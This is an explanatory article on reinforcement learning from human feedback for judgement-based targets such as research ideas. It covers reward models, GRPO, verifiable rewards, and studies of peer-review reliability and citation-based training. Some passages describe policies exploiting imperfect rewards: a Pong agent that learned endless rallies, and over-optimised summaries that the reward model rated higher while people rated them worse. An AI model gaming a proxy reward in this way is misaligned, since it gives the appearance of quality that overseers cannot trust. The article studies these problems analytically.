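# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for research quality and other targets that only judgement can assess

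## From human preferences to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the ones that earn a high reward become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and other developers adopted it for their own chatbots. Researchers have since applied it to research ideas, research plans and stories.

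Those newer uses share a difficulty, which is that each has a *judgement-based target*, a quality that someone can assess only by judgement. The worth of a research idea is one example. By contrast, a unit test can show that a program works, and an answer key can be used to check the answer to a sum. The *policy* is the model under training, which for a language model means a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. The *judge* is the person or model that scores or compares the responses. In the papers that established RLHF, the judges were people, mostly contractors, whom the field calls labellers.

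### Backflips, summaries, instructions

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. One task was to make a one-legged robot do a backflip. People can easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a reward function for one in terms of joint angles and velocities. So the researchers showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which looked more like the goal. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did, because a reward function learned from their comparisons scored the rest.

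*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language by training models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the posts' own writers had supplied. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate the human summaries. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, called this the first convincing demonstration that RLHF works on language models and on fuzzy goals.

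In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) went beyond summarising to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system, including requests for stories, lists of ideas, answers and rewrites. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This took a modest amount of feedback, which Leike puts at about 50,000 comparisons.

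### Collecting the comparisons

The InstructGPT team first had about 40 contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses, which gave a starting model that followed instructions passably. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a *pairwise preference*, a judgement that one of two outputs is better, with no score attached.

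Christiano and colleagues found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. To rule out human inconsistency, they also tested feedback from a program that knew the true reward. Learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the true scores on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. Neither method had a consistent advantage on the Atari games.

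Comparisons discard information. A pair of research plans in which one is slightly tidier counts as much as a pair in which one is sound and the other is hopeless. If both are hopeless, the labeller still picks a winner, and the label doesn't show that both were bad.

### Fitting the reward model

The next step turns a heap of verdicts into a function that can score any output. A *reward model* is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. To fit that number to pairwise preferences, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it sets

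P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The probability that the judge prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, the probability is 50%. When A's score is higher by 1, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

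The reward model starts out with poor scores, and training corrects them by means of a loss, a penalty that is large when the model assigned a low probability to what the judge actually chose:

loss = −log { 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))] }

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all the pairs.

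Under this formula, adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the data do not determine the zero point. Researchers fix it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not show that an idea is good.

The formula also assumes that everything can be scored on a single scale. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. When half the judges prefer a bold idea and the other half a careful one, the reward model fits the average, and the disagreement can't be distinguished from random error. Judges do make some random errors, even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

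Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as a second labeller would have. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Much higher accuracy would be hard to get from data like these. However, these figures cover only ordinary outputs of the kind the labellers had been ranking, and the policy will start to produce other kinds once it is trained against the reward model.

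### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, training can generate as many responses as it likes and score them all without asking anyone. The objective has a term for reward and a term that acts as a leash:

maximise  (expected reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the responses the policy now gives, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If the policy gives some response ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the *KL penalty* subtracts 0.23 points from that response's reward.

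Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of high-scoring response and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues had already shown what can happen when a policy moves away from the reward model's training data. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy had maximised that part. Collecting fresh comparisons during training prevented this.

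The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β at 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.1. The best policy therefore never produces a response that had zero probability under the starting model. This is harmless for summaries but a slight drawback for research ideas, because the term that keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable also keeps it near the ideas the starting model would have produced anyway.

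Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the probabilities of the policy and the starting model, and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy learns directly from the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

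Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm that turns scores into changes in the policy. The early papers on language models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, and limits how much a single step can change the policy. The expected score comes from another neural network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward.

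### GRPO, with four outputs

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the forecasting network. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and many of the later experiments on judgement-based targets use it or a variant. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each output's *advantage* is

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

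Suppose the policy writes four research plans for one question and a judge marks them out of ten. The average mark is 6.5. The squared distances from the average add up to 9, so the variance is 9/4 = 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Plan | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +2.5 | +1.67 |
| B | 6 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| C | 6 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| D | 5 | −1.5 | −1.00 |

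Every token of plan A, meaning every word or piece of a word in it, gets an advantage of +1.67, and the update makes those tokens more probable in that context. The tokens of B, C and D become less probable. This happens to B and C despite their passable marks, because they scored below the group's average. If all four plans had been poor, the least poor would still have had a positive advantage.

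Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small gaps between scores can produce the same advantages as large ones. Suppose the judge is a model that barely tells the plans apart and gives them 8.4, 8.1, 8.1 and 8.0. The advantages are exactly the same as in the table. This does no harm with a sound answer key, because a correct answer scores a full point more than a wrong one and the difference is real. With a judge, a gap of 0.3 may be noise, and GRPO amplifies it to the same strength as a gap of 3. If all the scores are identical, the policy learns nothing from the group.

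Larger groups make the average more stable. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, with β set to 0.04, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Later papers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *DéjàQ* (2026) includes it in its stated objective, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it. Both papers deal with mathematics, where a program checks the answers and no reward model is needed. One of the two reasons for the penalty, keeping outputs within the range that a reward model can score reliably, therefore does not apply. It does apply when a judge supplies the scores.

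### Rewards that a program can check

A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running unit tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, named training on such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Training for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, relies heavily on it.

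Lambert compares the two kinds of reward using simple examples. If a model has to sum all the primes below 20, a line of code can extract its final number, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. If it has to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, unit tests can run the function on inputs with known results. But an explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct answer to compare against, so someone or something has to weigh its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

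A checking program takes little compute, returns the same result every time, and doesn't reward an answer for sounding confident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, adds that these rewards are hard to game when the proxy equals the goal. That condition matters because code can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong.

Tasks vary in how far their answers can be checked without judgement. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe a spectrum with mathematics and code at one end, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing at the other end. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable" for an arrangement in which a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion in a written list, called a *rubric*, and adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. Some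 criteria are close to matters of fact, such as whether a research plan includes a control group. Others, such as whether the experiment is worth doing, still depend on judgement, even though the yes-or-no format makes them look like factual checks.

### Quality, verdict and prediction

RLHF involves three distinct things: the quality that the researchers want, the judge's verdict on it, and the reward model's prediction of that verdict. Training pushes the policy to maximise the prediction, which is called the *proxy reward*. The proxy reward can differ from the quality if the judge misjudges the work or the reward model mispredicts the verdict.

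Labellers' preferences can fail to reflect the quality researchers want. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarisation project, labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the model's work met their standard even though the researchers thought it fairly poor. In their own project, they avoided this problem by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback and sharing a chat room with them, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers. This worked because the researchers could describe what they wanted, a summary that conveys the post to someone who will never read it, and could check whether a summary did so. InstructGPT had a similar problem, because its labellers had not written the customers' prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted.

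The reward model's predictions can also differ from human judgements, most clearly over length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then compared the original and edited versions using other people and the reward model. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model favoured length more than the people did, so training a policy against it can encourage longer summaries than people want.

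More comparisons and a larger reward model improve predictions of the judge's verdict. In the summary experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Neither change makes the verdict itself a better measure of quality. *Lecture 9* (2026), which accompanies the textbook, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A reward model that perfectly predicts a mistaken judge's verdicts will reproduce the judge's mistakes.

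The usual safeguard is to use judges who had no part in the training. Ouyang and colleagues did this with a separate set of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. This result rules out a policy that has merely learned the quirks of 40 contractors, but not one with a flaw that both groups overlook.

*Over-optimisation* is training a policy past the point where increases in the proxy reward still improve its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately induced it by training a series of policies against one reward model, with the KL penalty at different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse even as the reward model predicted that they were getting better. At the highest levels of optimisation, its predictions ran opposite to people's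 preferences. Later work has measured how output quality rises and then falls with optimisation. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores are no longer a good measure of quality.

### Why following instructions was a comparatively easy case

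A labeller who compares two responses to an instruction can see nearly everything needed to judge them on the screen. If the customer asked for two paragraphs, or for a story about a bear that befriends a seal, the labeller can count the paragraphs or check that the story includes a seal. Stiennon and colleagues point out that an inaccurate summary is also easy to notice, because the labeller only has to read the original. Labellers do miss some faults, especially invented facts, but a few minutes' reading usually reveals most of what is wrong with a text. Their verdicts therefore stay close to the text's actual quality, and engineers can concentrate on predicting those verdicts.

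Leike generalises from cases like these in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, arguing that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including sports, smartphones and most jobs. If that holds, people can supervise models that work faster and better than they do. But the essay also notes that buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell without a laboratory whether a pill contains what the label promises or does any good, and that poor products often flood the market. Leike also grants that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, and that people already over-optimise measures such as citation counts. Even perfect agreement among experts about research would not show that they were right.

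The text of a research idea may not reveal its faults. A proposal can be clear, novel and well argued, and still fail because an effect turns out to be too small to measure, which nobody learns until someone has done the work. That can take months. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours. At 1,000 hours each, testing 10,000 ideas would take ten million hours of labour. The contractors who compared clips of a robot in 2017 needed three to five seconds for each choice.

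So the judge of a research idea nearly always judges the proposal as written, which means forecasting how well the idea will work. The reward model then predicts that forecast. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot demonstrate it. A backflip and a helpful answer to a customer's question both fit that description, but people may not be able to recognise a good research idea until the experiment has been run.

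## How far expert judgements of research can be trusted

An expert's forecast of how a research idea will turn out can be unreliable or invalid, and the two are easy to confuse. *Reliability* is how much different judges agree about the same work. *Validity* is how closely their verdicts match how the work turns out. Low reliability limits validity, because a verdict that changes with the judge cannot closely match the outcome. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which two committees both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree with each other, but their choices would be wrong.

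### Two committees for the same paper

Some of the best evidence on reliability comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups and had each group put the papers through the full review process, including author responses. Of the 166 papers that completed it, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have disagreed on 37.5% on average. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

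*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. This time the reviewers did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, whereas accepting papers at random at that year's acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1%. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Many of these disagreements were mild. The area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, had marked some papers as borderline, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if those near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

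Agreement was worst on the highest-rated papers. One committee chose 29 of the papers for talks or shorter "spotlight" presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a problem for training because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever judges rate highest. Agreement is also poor on mid-range papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis by Shah and colleagues that found reviewers agreed little more often than chance on a "messy middle" of papers, which made up 45% of NeurIPS papers in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

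To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014. It splits each score into three parts:

score = quality as all reviewers see it + this reviewer's leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variance was 1.28 for the part of the score that reviewers shared, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for opinion peculiar to one reviewer. Leniency aside, half of the variation in scores was therefore individual opinion. Pairwise preferences remove leniency, since a harsh judge is equally harsh on both papers, but leniency was the smallest of the three parts. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it contains whatever the reviewers have in common, including any mistake they all make.

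Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used a related model on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year. Simulated pairs of committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. These figures probably overstate the reviewers' reliability, because Huang had only their final scores, and reviewers' scores tend to converge during discussion.

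### Agreement about ideas that nobody has tried

Conference reviewers can see a paper's results, but *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how experts judge proposals without any. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose would not reveal the author. A panel of 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. They gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

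The reviewers agreed with one another much less than conference reviewers do. The team randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers about language models.

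Other researchers have since re-analysed the ratings of 98 of these ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports that two reviewers of the same idea gave novelty scores 1.8 points apart on average, more than twice the 0.8-point difference between the model's ideas and the researchers'. The two scores were identical 19.6% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.236. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split the novelty ratings in half at random and found a rank correlation of 0.262 between the halves. The 0.8-point difference can still be real, because averaging more than a hundred reviews on each side removes most of the noise, but a single review is very weak evidence about a single idea.

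Experts also often disagree when they compare ideas in pairs. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast over 6,000 votes on pairs of model-written ideas. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Alpha, another measure of agreement, was about 0.60 on the same data. That looks much better, most likely because voters could declare a tie, and alpha treats a tie against a win as only half a disagreement.

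*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two experts agreed on 12 of 15 comparisons of likely citation impact and 13 of 15 comparisons of originality. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement on citation impact could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The pairs may also have been easier to judge, since each compared a model's proposal with a reference proposal, and agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two items are.

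### Review scores and later citations

Agreement between experts matters less if their verdicts, averaged over enough people, are right. The usual way to check is to wait and count citations. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of the 414 accepted papers and their citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a weak correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

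Selection explains part of this result, because accepted papers all scored well and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Later studies of other samples found different correlations. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations for 126 ICLR papers. The correlation was above 0.4 within both the accepted and the rejected group, so the visibility that acceptance brings cannot explain all of it. *ReviewGuard* (2026) looked only at the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data and found a correlation of 0.18.

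Citations measure attention, which is one kind of success. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead measured the disruptiveness of more than 22,000 ICLR papers, meaning how far each paper turned later research in a new direction. Review scores had practically no correlation with disruptiveness (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers were no more disruptive than rejected ones. Reviewers therefore seem to have some ability to predict which finished papers others will cite, but no detectable ability to predict which will change the field's direction.

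### Carrying out the ideas

A more direct way to test research ideas is to carry them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out proposals from the 2024 study, 19 written by researchers and 24 by the model. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organisers then assigned each of them an idea at random so that they couldn't choose the most promising ones. They had three months and could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a four-page paper. A new panel of 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote four or five reviews of each project.

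| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure when judged as proposals, but lower on every measure once the projects were finished. Their scores fell by between one and two points, significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The final human lead is less certain, because it is not statistically significant when each project counts once. It becomes significant on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. Reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost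 equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, so careless execution does not explain the fall.

Readers of a proposal tend to assume that it will work. One reviewer from the ideation stage wrote that a model's idea would make a solid paper at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but might not lead to a paper if they failed. Reviewers who saw results marked down methods that barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which readers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

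Some of the model's plans were also unrealistic. One proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's outputs, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The researcher carrying out the idea used an automated judge instead to save time and money, and the final reviewers counted that as a weakness. In all, researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in six of the model's ideas. The gap between the two groups remains even without those six.

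The 2024 finding on novelty still describes how experts react to proposals, but it is no longer evidence that the model had better ideas. Among the ideas that people carried out, the model's 0.87-point lead in novelty became a 0.17-point deficit, although the core methods had not changed. The original novelty scores probably partly reflected how promising the proposals seemed overall. In the 2024 reviews, excitement correlated strongly with both novelty (0.72) and the overall score (0.85), while feasibility had almost no correlation with the overall score (0.10). A reward model trained on those reviews would learn to score exciting proposals highly, almost regardless of whether anyone could carry them out.

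Within each group, scores before execution also predicted scores afterwards poorly. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. With so few projects, chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, and noise in both sets of reviews would make any real correlation look weaker. The study exposes a weakness in the human reviewers' judgement, but it is no guide to the ideas of current models, because it covered only prompting methods and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

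### Experts against measured results

The execution study still relied on a panel's opinion at the end. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used benchmark results instead. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs from natural language processing. Most had published on the topic they judged. The majority answer was right for 48.9% of the pairs.

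That is about what guessing would achieve, but with only 45 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 63%. The team had also chosen a challenging subset of its pairs, and experts might do better on ordinary ones. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, reached only 60.0%.

The descriptions did contain usable clues. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a literature search tool, and it got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of the full test set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached 77.1% on a similar task with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Both models learned from measured outcomes. A reward model trained on the experts' votes would have had no such signal, because the votes were right no more often than chance.

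### What errors do to training

Whether bad labels ruin training depends on the kind of error. Suppose that careful judges would prefer plan A to plan B with probability p, and that random slips flip a share e of the labels. The label favours A in two cases: the judge prefers A and no slip occurs, or the judge prefers B and a slip reverses it. Adding the two gives

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

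With p at 0.9 and e at 0.3, the observed rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66. Plan A still wins more often than it loses, as it does for any e below 0.5, so the ranking stays the same. But under the Bradley–Terry model the gap in reward shrinks, from 2.2 points at a preference rate of 0.9 to 0.66 points at a rate of 0.66.

Buying more labels makes up for the lost signal, but it is expensive. For pairs close in quality, the number needed for the same precision grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 6.25 times as many at e = 0.3.

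Another remedy is to ask several people about each pair and take the majority answer. If three raters are each right 65% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.65³ = 0.275, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.444. The majority is therefore right about 72% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to 76%.

For training, though, it is often better to label new pairs than to label the same pairs repeatedly. By the rule above, 300 close pairs with one 65%-accurate label each are worth about 27 pairs with perfect labels, while 100 such pairs with three labels each are worth about 19. Repeated labels are worthwhile in test sets, where each answer needs to be right, and for measuring how far the judges agree.

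This arithmetic fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose every rater is right on the same 65% of pairs and is misled by the same feature on the other 35%. A majority vote is then right 65% of the time, whether there are three raters or three hundred. On the misleading pairs, e is greater than 0.5, and each extra label makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

The experts who judged pairs for Wen and colleagues seem to have made both kinds of error. Each expert's vote matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each vote counts towards the majority, so most of the experts' agreement is not evidence of shared opinion. The excess over 69% is more than chance would readily produce over 45 pairs, so the experts did share some opinions, but these did not make the majority any more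 accurate than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues identify one of these opinions, a frequent preference for the more mathematically complex idea even when it did worse.

Optimisation makes such a bias much more harmful than it was in the labels. If raters' fondness for mathematics adds one point to the reward of a proposal full of equations, and β is 0.1 as in the earlier example, such proposals will almost completely replace equally good plain ones. This happens because a shared preference pushes the policy in the same direction on every update, unlike random errors.

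More agreement among judges is therefore not always an improvement. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a committee is bound to make errors, varied errors may be better than consistent ones, which would exclude the same kind of paper every time. Si and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models used in place of human reviewers may be more consistent only because they rely on the same spurious cues.

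Discussion among raters carries the same risk. In *LitPivot* (2026), two experts rated only whether ideas were well grounded in the relevant literature. Three rounds of discussion and rewritten guidelines, taking about 140 minutes, raised their agreement (alpha) from 0.39 to 0.80. That looks like a real gain, because a reader can check this criterion against the literature. If two experts reached agreement about an idea's future impact through discussion, they could just have adopted each other's mistakes. *LitPivot* did not ask its experts to judge impact, because that would require carrying out the ideas.

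### Who should rate, and what it costs

The researchers in the forecasting experiment were specialists, but they did no better than chance. Specialists also do not reliably agree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of AI-written cancer research, two experts' scores for overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system being tested. Non-experts also agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.11 for quality, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

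Close knowledge of a paper may help someone judge it more than expertise in its field does. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, to rank their own submissions. The papers they ranked first received twice as many citations over the next 16 months as those they ranked last, and their rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been an author's first choice.

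Authors may promote their favourites harder, though the result held after the team allowed for self-citation and early posting. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time. A proposal that a policy has just generated has no human author to ask, so the nearest substitute is a rater with time to study it closely.

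People without specialist knowledge do well on questions that have a checkable answer. To clean their test set, Wen and colleagues hired 16 students of computer science and electronic engineering to check the label on each pair against the original papers. They paid $5 for each check, deducted $3 for an error and gave $3 to whoever caught it. Over four rounds, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Generalists like these could check whether a research plan includes a control group or misreports an earlier result, and crowd workers could do the simplest of these checks. None of these studies tested whether crowd workers can forecast research outcomes. Since specialists were close to chance, there is little reason to expect better from people who would have to judge a proposal by how it reads.

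The price of a judgement rises steeply with the evidence behind it.

| Task | Average time | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two ideas works better (Wen and colleagues) | 9 minutes | about $6 |
| Review a proposal (Si and colleagues, 2024) | 32 minutes | $25 |
| Review a finished short paper (Si and colleagues, 2025) | 53 minutes | $50 |
| Carry out an idea (Si and colleagues, 2025) | 103 hours | about $2,660, plus computing |

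If each expert comparison between research ideas takes nine minutes and costs $6, collecting about 50,000 of them, as many as InstructGPT used, would take 7,500 hours and cost about $300,000. A large developer could afford that, but finding the experts would be harder, since a panel of 25 would have to work 300 hours each. The same $300,000 would pay people to carry out a little over 110 ideas. Those results would be much better evidence than the comparisons, but far too few to train a reward model in the usual way.

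Automated execution may ease that choice. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements ideas for training language models, runs the experiments and measures whether performance improves. An evolutionary search that used these measurements as feedback found methods that beat standard baselines by a wide margin. Reinforcement learning on the same feedback raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the policy converged on safe, simple ideas.

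## Training on citations and peer-review scores

Citations, conference review scores and journals' acceptance decisions record many of the judgements that researchers make about one another's work. Several groups have used these records in place of hired raters, because they contain far more judgements than anyone could afford to commission. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers in which one had clearly more citations than the other. Wen and colleagues needed $6 and nine minutes for each expert comparison, and at that rate, labelling as many pairs would cost about $4.3 million and take 108,000 hours.

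Another advantage of citations is that they come after someone has done the work and others have had a chance to build on it. A reward model trained on citations might therefore avoid the errors hired experts make, provided that citations reflect an idea's worth.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Raw citation counts make poor labels, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they could pair a paper that had 20 citations with one that had 12, but the less-cited paper in a pair could have at most 70 if the other had 100. Physics papers made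 up 83% of the pairs.

They then trained a range of judge models, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The judge model gets the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the one with more citations. Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per pair, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The reward is verifiable because the citation counts are on record, but nobody can verify the assumption that the more cited paper had the better idea.

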